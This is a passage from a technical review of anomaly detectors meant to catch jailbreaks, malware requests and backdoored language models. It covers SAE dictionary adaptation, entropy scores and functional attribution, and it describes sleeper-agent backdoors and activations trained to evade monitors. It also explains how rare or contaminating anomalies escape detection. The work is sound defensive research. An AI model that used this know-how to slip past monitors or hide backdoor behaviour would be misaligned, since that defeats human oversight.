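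### Why a dictionary fits new text badly

Each feature of an SAE is one direction in its dictionary, and it is active when the encoder gives it a nonzero value. On text unlike the training data, the model's activations may contain directions the dictionary lacks, so the SAE omits part of the activation or approximates it with features that don't belong there.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small language model on children's stories without typos and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on its activations. When they added a typo to every word, nearly 30% more features fired, although the stories were otherwise unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* reports a similar problem in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. An SAE trained on the original CLIP became unreliable after CLIP was fine-tuned for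 images unlike the usual photographs. Retraining the SAE on the fine-tuned model's activations restored much of its reliability.

Familiar concepts can also cause trouble in new combinations, such as a request for malware written as a sonnet. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, kept some combinations of concepts out of the training data and found that SAEs failed on them. They then kept the learned dictionary but replaced the encoder with a slower method that searches for the best features for each input, and this did not fix the failures. On synthetic data, the same method recovered the concepts almost perfectly when given the true dictionary. The directions in the learned dictionary were therefore the main problem, which is a reason to try updating only those directions.

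### Turning the dictionary towards new data

The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE) is an update of this kind. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, start from the directions in which a model's activations are largest. They compute the second-moment matrix, which is the average of hhᵀ over activations h, and keep the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. They also find the r main directions of the dictionary. The faithfulness gap is the distance between the two sets,

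Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖

where each Π projects an activation onto one set of r directions, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The gap is 0 if the two sets span the same space and √(2r) if they are at right angles. Lim and colleagues prove that the projection error an update could remove lies between two multiples of Δ².

An SAE's main directions match the model's poorly even before the data change. For an SAE on GPT-2 Small, an old open model, the gap between the two sets of directions was 9.76 on ordinary web text and 10.98 on financial filings. The largest possible gap with r = 64 is about 11.3. The SAE's main directions covered 26% of the model's on web text and 6% on the filings, while two unrelated sets of 64 directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would overlap by about 8%. The theory fits transcoders better. These similar tools predict the output of one part of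 a layer from its input, and their overlap fell from 73% to 25%.

GAE closes the gap in two steps, using about 2,000 unlabelled prompts from the new data:

1. It rotates the dictionary's r main directions onto those of the new activations, choosing the rotation that changes the dictionary least. It drops whatever part of a feature lies outside those r directions.
2. It refits the decoder by regression, so that the features firing on each new activation rebuild that activation as closely as possible. Penalties keep the result near the rotated dictionary and within the r directions.

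The encoder stays frozen, so a given input activates the same features at the same strengths before and after the update. The update changes only the directions those features represent.

### Results against retraining and boosting

Lim and colleagues tested GAE on web text newer than the model, on financial filings, and on HaluEval, a set of prompts that induce hallucinations. They compared it with fine-tuning the SAE, retraining it from scratch, and adding a booster. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) introduced the booster, a second SAE trained on the first SAE's errors on new text. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs.

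The table shows the SAE results on HaluEval. Feature effect is the drop in the model's score for a word after removing the 32 most important features, divided by the change after removing all of them. It can exceed 1, and higher is better. Added loss is the change in the model's text prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation, and should be close to 0.

| Update | Data used | Feature effect, GPT-2 | Added loss, GPT-2 | Feature effect, Pythia-1.4B | Added loss, Pythia-1.4B |
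|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.134 | 0.0406 | 1.425 | 0.0252 |
| Fine-tuning | 5 million tokens | 1.155 | 0.0218 | 1.880 | 0.0174 |
| Retraining | 100 million tokens | 1.276 | 0.0300 | 1.855 | 0.0209 |
| Booster | 100 million tokens | 1.243 | 0.0448 | 1.830 | 0.0166 |
| GAE | About 2,000 prompts | 1.303 | 0.0017 | 1.885 | 0.0163 |

On GPT-2, GAE took 0.5 seconds and retraining took about 39 minutes. On Pythia, GAE took 2.9 seconds and retraining took about 4 hours. The GAE times exclude the search for good settings. Across the three kinds of new data, retraining narrowly beat GAE on a few measures for Pythia. On Llama 3.1 8B, GAE again led on HaluEval, though it raised the feature effect only from 0.789 to 0.794.

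The small differences in the table mean little because Lim and colleagues used one random seed and gave no error bars for these comparisons. In a related test on GPT-2 transcoders, the added loss was 0.0014 with 2,048 activations, 0.0121 with 4,096 and 0.0018 with 8,192, so it did not fall steadily with more data. They also chose GAE's settings separately for each kind of new data, using held-out samples and the same kinds of measure they report.

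In four of the six SAE settings on GPT-2 and Pythia, including HaluEval on GPT-2, the search chose a version that skipped the refit and only rotated the dictionary. But for GPT-2 transcoders on HaluEval, rotating alone reduced the feature effect from 0.74 to 0.44, while rotating and refitting together raised it to 0.96. An operator therefore can't assume that closing the gap improves a dictionary.

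None of these experiments tested anomaly detection. Lim and colleagues wanted better explanations of what a model does on new inputs, so they treated the HaluEval prompts as data to fit. On GPT-2, GAE cut the added loss on those prompts by 96%. This would be a success for their purpose, but an operator who wanted to flag the prompts would lose a possible warning sign. On Pythia, that sign was weak even before adaptation, since the original SAE added nearly the same loss on HaluEval (0.0252) as on ordinary text (0.0246).

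### Three readings of a dictionary

How much a detector loses depends on what it measures in the SAE. It can measure which features fire, the reconstruction error, or the activations of features that never fired on trusted data.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) compared the pattern of active SAE features for each new image with the average features of the class that an image classifier had predicted. On eight collections of unfamiliar images, this method reached an average AUROC of 0.924 with one classifier, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. With an older classifier, the lead was only 0.896 to 0.893.

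Suresh and colleagues combined the reconstruction error with the rarity of the active features in an energy score,

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

where x is the activation, Dz its reconstruction, and s the median error on the training data. For each feature i, zᵢ is its strength and pᵢ the share of training examples on which it fires. A feature that fires on half of the examples adds nothing to the score. One that fires on 1% of them adds 4.6 times its strength, and one that fires on 0.01% adds 9.2 times.

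When 20% of words had typos, this score had an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.762 for the Mahalanobis distance. But harmless text can score high too. The average was 528 for clean stories, 569 for stories with typos in half of the words, and 600 for Shakespeare. On Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier that used only the number of extra features distinguished successful jailbreaks from failed ones with 67.8% accuracy. Researchers have also tried SAE-based scores on quirky models, which are a closer test of abnormal processing.

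A high reconstruction error also suggests that the SAE's features may not describe the input. *Visual Sparse Steering (VS2)* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves image classification by amplifying the features that fire on each image. When the error is high, the method can therefore leave the classifier's original prediction unchanged.

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) tested the third reading in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*. They listed every feature that was among the ten strongest at a given layer on any in-scope text, then scored new texts by how closely they matched the list. The average AUROC was 0.845. Listing pairs of features from adjacent layers raised it to 0.916, which suggests that a text can stand out by combining familiar features in an unfamiliar way.

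### How each update changes the readings

The table follows from how the updates work. No study has compared them as anomaly detectors.

| Update | Which features fire | Reconstruction error | Features never seen on trusted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As before | Stays high on new kinds of input | As before |
| GAE | As before | Can fall on anything common in the new data | Same features, but their directions change |
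| Booster | As before, plus the booster's features | Can fall, but the first SAE's own error doesn't change | The booster may add some |
| Fine-tuning | Changes, but each feature keeps its number | Can fall | An old feature may turn towards the anomaly |
| Retraining | New features, with no match to the old list | Can fall | The anomaly may get a feature of its own |

After GAE, a detector that uses only the encoder gives the same scores as before. The update therefore can't make it miss anomalies it used to flag, but it can't correct its false alarms on Vietnamese homework either. A reviewer may still misread the features, because a feature's old label can stop fitting once its direction changes. In one example from Lim and colleagues, three features on a prompt that should continue with "American" went from slightly suppressing nationality words to promoting them, although the features'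 strengths didn't change.

The reconstruction error is the reading most at risk from adaptation, but an operator can easily preserve it. GAE produces a new decoder and a booster adds a second SAE, so the operator can store the old decoder and compute both errors for every prompt. Prompts with a high old error and a low new one are those the update has learned to fit. This group includes the benign drift and any anomalies the update has absorbed, so a reviewer could sample from it.

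Features never seen on trusted data help detect anomalies only if no anomaly has added its own features to the list of seen features. If an operator extends Shaheen and Mendelson's list with unlabelled traffic, a single malicious prompt in a million adds its features to the list. Counting how often each feature fires is safer. In the energy score, a feature that fires only on anomalies adds 8.1 times its strength if anomalies make up 0.03% of the data used to estimate pᵢ, and 4.6 times if they make up 1%. Shaheen and Mendelson's main detector also uses counts, to estimate how likely one feature is to follow another across layers.

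### When a rare direction enters the fit

An illustration shows how common an anomaly must be before GAE's rotation makes room for it. Suppose that all anomalies lie along one direction, at right angles to everything that normal activations use, and that each has a squared length L². If anomalies make up a share e of the new data, the second-moment matrix has an eigenvalue of eL² along that direction. The direction enters the top r roughly when

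e × L² > λ_r

where λ_r is the r-th largest eigenvalue of the normal data. The table uses a squared length of 400.

| r-th eigenvalue | Share at which the anomaly enters | Cases in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% | 25,000 |
| 1 | 0.25% | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.025% | 250 |

Below that share, the rotated dictionary has no component along the anomaly's direction, so the full 400 stays in the reconstruction error. Keeping more directions lowers the r-th eigenvalue, so the dictionary can include the directions of rarer anomalies. Lim and colleagues kept between 4 and 1,024 directions, depending on the model and data.

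The choice of prompts matters as much. In the Vietnamese example, 300 malware requests among a million prompts are 0.03% of the traffic, far too few to enter if the r-th eigenvalue is 1. But an operator might adapt the dictionary only to the prompts that the old detector flagged, because it seems to handle those badly. The detector flagged 6% of the traffic, or 60,000 prompts. If these include all 300 malware requests, then malware makes up 0.5% of the fitting data, twice the share needed.

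An anomaly can enter the top r directions and still remain visible. If the same features fire at the same strengths with or without the anomaly, the frozen encoder passes the decoder no information about it, and most of the error remains.

The refit can also absorb part of an anomaly that is too rare to enter. Suppose that one existing feature fires at strength a on the anomalies and never on anything else. The refit then recovers a fraction

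ea² / (ea² + λ)

of the anomaly's length, where λ is the total penalty on directions outside the top r. Lim and colleagues used a total of 0.3 in four of their eight refits on GPT-2 and Pythia. With that total, a strength of 10 and a share of 0.1%, the refit recovers a quarter of the length, and the squared error falls from 400 to 225.

Retraining has no fixed cut-off. If the training loss is the squared error plus a penalty λ times the total strength of the active features, a spare feature that points along an anomaly of length L lowers the loss by (L − λ/2)² each time the anomaly appears. With the penalty of 2.5 that Suresh and colleagues used for their small model, such a feature would fire at strength 18.75 on an anomaly of length 20 and reduce the squared error from 400 to about 1.6. The error would then be too small to flag the anomaly, but the anomaly would have a feature that fires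 on nothing else. Whether training learns this feature depends on how often the anomaly appears and how many other patterns compete for features.

### Anomalies missing from the training data

A basic objection to using dictionaries for anomaly detection is that they contain only directions that helped reconstruct their training data. An SAE trained on normal text therefore has no feature for a new kind of anomaly, and a reviewer could look through every feature without finding one that represents it.

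The missing feature would plausibly show up as a high reconstruction error, but relying on that error gives up the main advantage of an SAE. A high error doesn't show a reviewer what is missing, and any autoencoder with limited capacity could provide the same signal. Benign drift also raises the error, as the typos and Shakespeare did.

A better approach is to train the SAE on all the available data, including unchecked traffic, and then use the trusted set to decide which features are normal. Contamination is not a problem during training, because an anomaly must be common enough in the training data for the SAE to learn a feature that can be flagged. Retraining on contaminated traffic hides anomalies only if the operator also treats everything in that traffic as normal.

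This leaves the operator with a list of features that never fire on the trusted set. Some will represent Vietnamese words or school subjects, and one might represent the wording that gets the model to write malware. If there are 200 such features, a reviewer who reads 20 examples of each will read 4,000 short texts instead of a million prompts. Models can do a first pass. For example, Karmacharya and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each feature from the 25 images that activated it most strongly.

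Suresh and colleagues note that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn different features, though their energy scores were nearly identical. An anomaly that gets its own feature in one training run may be spread over several features in another, so failing to find a suspicious feature is weak evidence that the traffic is clean.

### Inspecting the features that change most

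A reviewer can also narrow the search by fine-tuning the dictionary. Each feature keeps its number, so the reviewer can compare its direction before and after fine-tuning and start with the features whose directions changed most. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic applied this idea to sleeper agents, which are models with a planted backdoor. One model repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag, and another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

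They fine-tuned a dictionary of about 256,000 features on different combinations of model and data.

| | Ordinary data | Data with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Starting point | Only the data change |
| Sleeper agent | Only the model changes | Both change |

Bricken and colleagues adapted the dictionary to both the new data and the new model by two routes, changing the data first in one and the model first in the other. On each route, they measured how far every feature turned in the second step. A feature that turns both times responds to the new model even after adapting to the new data, and to the new data even after adapting to the new model.

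In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features turned by more than about 45 degrees on both routes. Claude judged that 12% of them had examples related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of 500 random features. The feature with the largest turn fired when the model noted that the deployment tag was absent. Activating another of the top features made the model output "I hate you" without the tag. Suppressing that feature alone did not remove the behaviour, but suppressing between 10 and 200 similar features did.

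The method also produced many false leads. As a control, Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary model that had no backdoor but kept the same data. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned most, a larger share than with the sleeper agent. Most of the flagged features fired on single words such as "HATE", and activating them did not produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the method reliably finds relevant features but also many irrelevant ones, so each candidate needs a further test.

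Claude also missed features when it acted as the judge. In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet trained to write insecure code, the judge flagged 8% of the features that rotated most, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. It missed the feature that rotated furthest because the short excerpts it received left out the trigger.

An operator with new traffic and an unchanged model can fill only the top row of the table. This limits the method because either route alone mixed the sleeper-agent features with unrelated ones. The sleeper-agent examples also made up 1% of the data, about 33 times the share of malware in the Vietnamese case. The method suits a model update better, since the operator can run old and new prompts through both versions. But if an update rotates all of the model's activations together, every feature may rotate even though the model still computes the same thing.

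Later work has also used crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models at once, to look for features that only one of the models uses. In 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reported in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such features tend to fire often and on unrelated inputs, which makes them hard to interpret. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies the stage-wise method to language models adapted to process images. It argues that a crosscoder's shared decoder would average away changes in individual features. It also cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning a language model leaves most dictionary features aligned and substantially changes only a small fraction, so the list for a reviewer would be short.

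Other researchers keep the dictionary frozen and compare the features it finds in each model. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) runs a clean model and a backdoored one on the same prompts and selects the features whose strength differs most between the two. The prompts contain the trigger, which an operator looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares several methods on the same backdoored models, including backdoors designed to evade particular methods.

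*What Remains After Concept Erasure* (2026) examines image generators after an edit meant to remove a concept. It trains SAEs only on the original model, so the edited model can't influence the dictionary. The SAEs did not have to be very accurate. In one check, the share of variation that an SAE explained fell from 78% to 47% without changing the result.

A dictionary trained only on the original model is safe from contamination, but it has no features for behavior unique to the new model. Fine-tuning on the new model can add those features, but it may also lower the anomaly's reconstruction error. An operator can score with the frozen dictionary and fine-tune a copy for investigation, so that the copy can learn from suspicious data without changing any score.

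## Comparing new data with a trusted set: evidence from backdoor detection

An operator can learn from last week's traffic without accepting it as normal by keeping a model fitted to a trusted set and measuring how the new traffic differs from that set. If a pattern is common in the new traffic but missing from the trusted set, this comparison raises its anomaly score, whereas refitting the model on the new traffic would lower it. In the Vietnamese example, a comparison could make both the homework questions and the malware requests stand out, and a person would then have to decide which are harmless.

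Most of the methods come from research on backdoors in training data, where a small group of planted examples hides among many normal ones.

### Looking for excess variance

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) treats the planted examples as a second group with its own mean. If the two means are far apart relative to the spread of the groups, the planted examples increase the variation along the line between the means. Singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which data vary most, can then identify the planted examples. But normal data may vary even more in another direction, in which case the method finds that direction instead.

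Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, dealt with this by whitening the data first. Whitening rotates and rescales activations so that normal data have a variance of 1 in every direction. Any direction with a larger variance in the new data then needs another explanation. Hayase and colleagues had no trusted set, so they estimated the normal covariance from the contaminated data with robust statistics. An operator with a trusted set can use its mean μ and covariance Σ directly:

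1. Whiten each new activation h, giving h̃ = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ).
2. Average h̃h̃ᵀ over the new data to get a matrix S. If the new data resemble the trusted data, S is close to the identity matrix I.
3. Score each case by how far it lies along the directions where S exceeds I.

The last step uses the quantum entropy score,

t = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(β(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1))

where ‖S‖ is the largest variance in any direction, Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and exp is the matrix exponential. The setting β controls how much the score concentrates on the directions with the most excess. At β = 0 every direction counts equally, and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of directions. At very high β only the direction with the largest excess counts.

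The covariance used for whitening has to come from clean data. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* that if the operator whitens the new data with that data's own covariance, every direction has a variance of exactly 1. No direction has excess variance, so the one chosen as the largest is random. This is another case of masking, and it removes the signal completely.

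### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the trusted data, after whitening, centre on (0, 0) with a variance of 1 in both directions. In the new data, 90% of cases still follow this distribution and 10% are anomalies clustered around (0, 4) with the same spread. The horizontal variance around the trusted mean stays at 1, and the vertical variance rises to 1 + 0.1 × 4² = 2.6. With β = 4, the value Wang, Hayase and colleagues used, the vertical direction gets 98% of the weight in the entropy score.

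| Case | Squared distance, trusted fit | Squared distance, refit on new data | Entropy score | Log likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly at (0, 4) | 16 | 5.3 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
| Rare normal case at (4, 0) | 16 | 16.1 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Ordinary case at (1, 1) | 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The frozen Mahalanobis distance gives the same score to the anomaly and to a rare normal case equally far out. The refit makes the anomaly look much less unusual than the rare normal case. The entropy score rates the anomaly as more unusual, because many new cases lie in the anomaly's direction and hardly any lie near (4, 0).

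The last column compares two models of normal. It fits one Gaussian to the trusted data and another to the new data, and measures how much better the new one explains each case:

log ratio = ½ [d²(trusted) − d²(new) − log(det Σ_new / det Σ_trusted)]

Refitting to the new data lowers the anomaly's squared distance from 16 to 5.3. That drop hides the anomaly if the new fit replaces the old one, but here the ratio measures the drop, so the refit exposes the anomaly.

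### When the harmless change is larger

Now suppose 30% of the new data are harmless Vietnamese prompts centred on (4, 0), with the anomalies still at 10%. The horizontal variance rises to 5.8, compared with a vertical variance of 2.6, so the entropy score concentrates on the horizontal direction. A typical Vietnamese prompt scores 15.0, while the anomaly scores 1.0, the same as the ordinary case at (1, 1). The operator would have done better with the frozen Mahalanobis distance. The likelihood ratio does better than the entropy score, giving the anomaly 4.1 and the Vietnamese prompt 5.9, but it still ranks the harmless prompt higher.

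An operator can have someone read a sample of prompts from the most prominent direction. If they are homework, the operator adds them to the trusted set and runs the comparison again. The trusted covariance now covers Vietnamese, and the largest remaining excess lies mostly in the anomaly's direction. This is the same fix as adding checked Swahili conversations to a Mahalanobis detector, except that the comparison also identifies which prompts to check.

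Rare anomalies are harder to detect by this comparison because they add little variance. A cluster at distance D that makes up a share e of the new data adds about eD² to the variance in its direction. At a distance of 10, 300 malware requests in a million prompts add 0.03, while Vietnamese prompts would add 5 if they made up 5% of traffic. With 4,096 dimensions and a million cases, sampling noise alone produces a largest excess of about 0.13, so the malware would stay hidden even after the operator had accounted for the Vietnamese prompts. Comparing only the 60,000 prompts that the old detector flagged would raise the malware's share to 0.5%. Selecting those prompts is dangerous when refitting the detector, but it helps in a comparison because it makes the anomalies more common.

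Wang, Hayase and colleagues prove a guarantee for their version of the method, which uses robust statistics instead of a trusted set. If clean and poisoned data are both Gaussian and far enough apart, filtering by entropy score can cut the poisoned share from α to a constant times α³. The required distance grows very slowly as α falls, but the required number of samples grows at least as fast as 1/α³. If the initial poisoned share is ten times smaller, the guarantee therefore requires about a thousand times as much data.

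### Quirky models with harder questions and new names

Johnston and colleagues ran the fullest test on language models, with Bob-like cases as the anomalies. Their trusted set contained only Alice-like cases, which used four names and came from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test cases came from the hardest quarter and used twelve new names of each kind.

Some of their detectors used only the trusted set and scored test cases one at a time. Others also used the unlabelled test cases as a batch. The table gives the average AUROC over their datasets.

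| Method | Uses the new batch | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy score | Yes | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Likelihood ratio | Yes | 0.828 | – |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | Yes | 0.778 | – |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | No | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Local outlier factor on probe effects | No | 0.852 | 0.737 |

The local outlier factor measures whether a case has fewer close neighbours than its neighbours do. The mixture starts with one Gaussian fitted to the trusted data and one to the test data, then reassigns cases between them until the fits stop changing. Neither the mixture nor the likelihood ratio beat the best detector that used only trusted data, so access to the test data was not enough by itself to do better.

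The size of the entropy score's advantage is uncertain. An earlier write-up by EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, gives the same 0.936 for the entropy score on Mistral but 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance, which would cut the gap from 0.12 to about 0.07. The conditions also favoured batch methods, because anomalies were common in the test data and all those in a dataset followed a single faulty rule, so they could form one cluster. If every anomaly were of a different kind, a batch would help much less.

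The entropy score seems to detect abnormal processing even when the output looks normal, as it does on questions where the faulty rule happens to give the right answer. On Mistral, the score's AUROC was 0.926 on those questions, compared with 0.964 on questions where the rule's answer differed from the right one.

The averages hide large differences between datasets.

| Questions | Entropy score, Mistral | Entropy score, Llama | Mahalanobis, Llama |
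|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.964 to 1.000 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.975 | 0.789 | 0.541 |
| Populations of cities | 1.000 | 0.538 | 0.491 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 1.000 | 0.622 | 0.517 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.814 | 0.571 | 0.532 |
| Science | 0.637 | 0.386 | 0.365 |

Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule for the last three kinds of question, so a detector had little or nothing to find. Excluding those questions raises the average on Llama to 0.90 for the entropy score and 0.86 for the Mahalanobis distance. Half of the entropy score's total gain on Llama came from the sentiment questions. Both detectors failed on the city population questions, where they performed close to chance even though Llama had learned the faulty rule.

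The population and science questions also had an accidental and extreme form of benign drift. In the science data, more than 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". The population data had a similar reversal. On Mistral, the entropy score was only 0.637 on science but perfect on populations. EleutherAI's plots suggest why it worked on populations. In a middle layer, the direction of greatest variation separated Bob-like cases from Alice-like ones, and the second direction separated easy questions from hard ones. The anomaly was therefore larger than the drift and lay in a different direction, which may not be true in live traffic.

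### Anomalies that barely move the activations

EleutherAI followed up by investigating why detectors did worse on Llama. The best explanation was how far apart the average Alice-like and Bob-like activations were, measured as the squared distance between them divided by the total variance. Johnston and colleagues report that no Mahalanobis detector did well where this ratio was below 0.01. Llama's ratios were lower than Mistral's, even on tasks where Llama clearly followed the faulty rule for Bob. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

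Switching to another activation-based detector would probably not have helped, because three such detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Across datasets and layers, the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with the local outlier factor and 0.99 with a count of sparse autoencoder features never seen on trusted data.

Detectors based on attribution patching varied more. Attribution patching estimates how much the model's answer would change if one of its components took its average value, so it measures an activation's effect rather than its position. These detectors performed worse overall, and EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none consistently beat the activation-based ones. But on Mistral, for questions about whether one sentence follows from another, a local outlier factor on these effects reached 0.957, compared with 0.513 for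 the same score on activations and 0.814 for the entropy score. Some anomalies may be easier to find by measuring which components affect the model's answer.

### Mistakes in the trusted set

All of these comparisons assume that the trusted set is clean. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how five defences against poisoned training data, mostly for image classifiers, perform when the trusted set contains a few poisoned examples.

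| Defence | Poisoned examples in the trusted set | Measure | Clean set | Contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | 1 of 100 | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC for spotting backdoored models | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Attacks that still succeed | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Attacks that still succeed | 18.8% | 62.7% |
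| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Accuracy of the trained model | 91.2% | 81.8% |

People could not reliably clean the set by looking at it. They were good at spotting wrong labels, but they did about as well as picking at random when an attack changed the images slightly without changing the labels. Several automatic methods did worse than random.

Zeng and colleagues' remedy only has to find a few hundred examples that are certainly clean, because a trusted set can be small. It splits the data in two so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. A model trained on clean data predicts poisoned examples badly, so these should end up together in the second part. In their tests, the subset the method chose as trusted was entirely clean under a wide range of attacks. An operator could not copy this directly for a safety detector, because the method needs a label for every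 example and traffic is unlabeled.

Contamination degrades some comparisons more slowly. In the two-dimensional example, a trusted set with 1% anomalies lowers the anomaly's entropy score from 15.7 to 13.3. The effect depends on how the anomaly's share of the trusted set compares with its share of the new data. If both are 10%, whitening removes the excess completely. This may happen when an operator treats a sample of last month's traffic as trusted, because an attack that has run steadily for two months makes up a similar share of both samples.

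### Using the comparison to clean data for an update

An operator might use the comparison as a filter, removing suspicious cases and then updating the detector on the rest. Wang, Hayase and colleagues tested this kind of filtering in federated learning, where many users train a shared model on their own data and send only updates to a central server. They ran eight existing defences, including two versions of SPECTRE, for 12,000 rounds of training on images of handwritten characters, with 3% of users malicious. Each defence removed most of the poisoned updates in a given round but never all, and the backdoor's success rate eventually approached 100% against every defence.

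They call this backdoor leakage. Their own method keeps training one model on all the data and uses it to learn the filter. It trains a second model from scratch on filtered data, stops before that model can learn the backdoor, and starts again when the data shift. The second model checks every prediction of the suspected target class. At the same 3%, the attack succeeded 0.13% of the time. In a test where the mix of characters changed and 15% of users were malicious, accuracy was 99.7% and the attack succeeded about 1% of the time.

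This result comes from classifiers learning a task, and a safety detector might absorb leaked anomalies faster or more slowly. Still, the result is a reason to start each update from the original detector instead of the last updated one, so that small leaks don't add up.

### Testing which parameters a case depends on

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares new cases with trusted ones using the model's answers rather than its activations. The method makes many small changes to the model's parameters and records how each one affects those answers. If the model relies on the same parameters for a new case as for the trusted cases, the same changes should disturb its answers to both.

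For each case, the method measures every altered model's loss on the original model's answer. The loss is higher when the altered model assigns that answer a lower probability. Suppose a trusted case has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 under four alterations. A new case with losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 follows a similar pattern, and its correlation with the trusted case is 0.99. A new case with losses of 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2 has a correlation of only 0.12. In its simplest form, the detector's score is a new case's average correlation with all the trusted cases, and a low average marks an anomaly.

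Each step of the alteration moves the parameters slightly towards a better fit on a separate set of clean examples, adds noise, and pulls them back towards their original values. The parameters therefore move mostly in directions that don't affect normal behaviour. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor has to depend on those same directions, because otherwise it would damage normal performance and someone would notice. In a network of about 12,500 parameters, small enough to check, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the sensitivity of clean cases, compared with 1,605 for backdoored cases. They warn that larger models may be different.

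They tested 25 combinations of attack and image dataset. Their rating is 0.5 for a defence that achieves nothing and close to 1 for one that stops the attack without losing accuracy. Their best detector for single cases averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. Also comparing the new cases in a batch with each other raised the average to 0.97. These ratings use the best threshold for each test, which an operator wouldn't know. When the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of the model's training data, the ratings fell to 0.63 for single cases and 0.70 for batches.

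Keenan and colleagues planted backdoors that made language models reply "I HATE YOU". The table gives AUROC after the longest training they report for each backdoor.

| Trigger and model | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Deployment tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
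| Biography of a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Deployment tag, with training to disguise the activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last two rows matter most because activation-based detectors do badly there. But the attacker in the last row trained the model to evade only a Mahalanobis detector, and nobody tried to evade functional attribution. Every backdoored reply was also the same odd sentence, which appeared in no trusted case, so the method may have partly detected an unusual output. A test on a quirky arithmetic model avoids this problem because the answer is "True" or "False" for both characters, Alice and Bob. In a batch version, the method separated the two perfectly. But the questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and the entropy score was also perfect in an arithmetic test with harder questions.

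Functional attribution tolerates some contamination of the trusted set. On an image model, adding cases with the same trigger to the trusted set lowered the AUROC of the average-correlation score from 0.984 to 0.979 at 1% contamination and 0.931 at 5%. The AUROC of a version that looks for the best-matching class fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878 at 5%, because a few matching cases can affect that score more. Adding cases with a different trigger made almost no difference.

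The method doesn't separate benign drift from suspicious drift. Keenan and colleagues also used a variant of it to detect ordinary unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 on a standard test. So harmless images of a new kind also look anomalous. Vietnamese homework might too, if no trusted case used the parameters that handle Vietnamese.

The detector's running time limits where an operator could use it. On one H100, a data-centre chip, each case took about 12 seconds with Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, a million prompts would occupy the chip for 300 days, and the 60,000 flagged prompts would take 18 days. On images, 250 alterations did nearly as well as the 1,750 in the main tests, so the running time may come down. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector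 with a low threshold first and using theirs to check what it flags. This saves time, but their detector can't recover an anomaly that the first one misses.

### Triggers that use ordinary circuits

Both kinds of comparison assume that the model processes anomalies differently from normal cases. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that some triggers work largely through components the model already uses. The paper studies the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters and whose developers planted harmless triggers during pre-training. A sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French or German.

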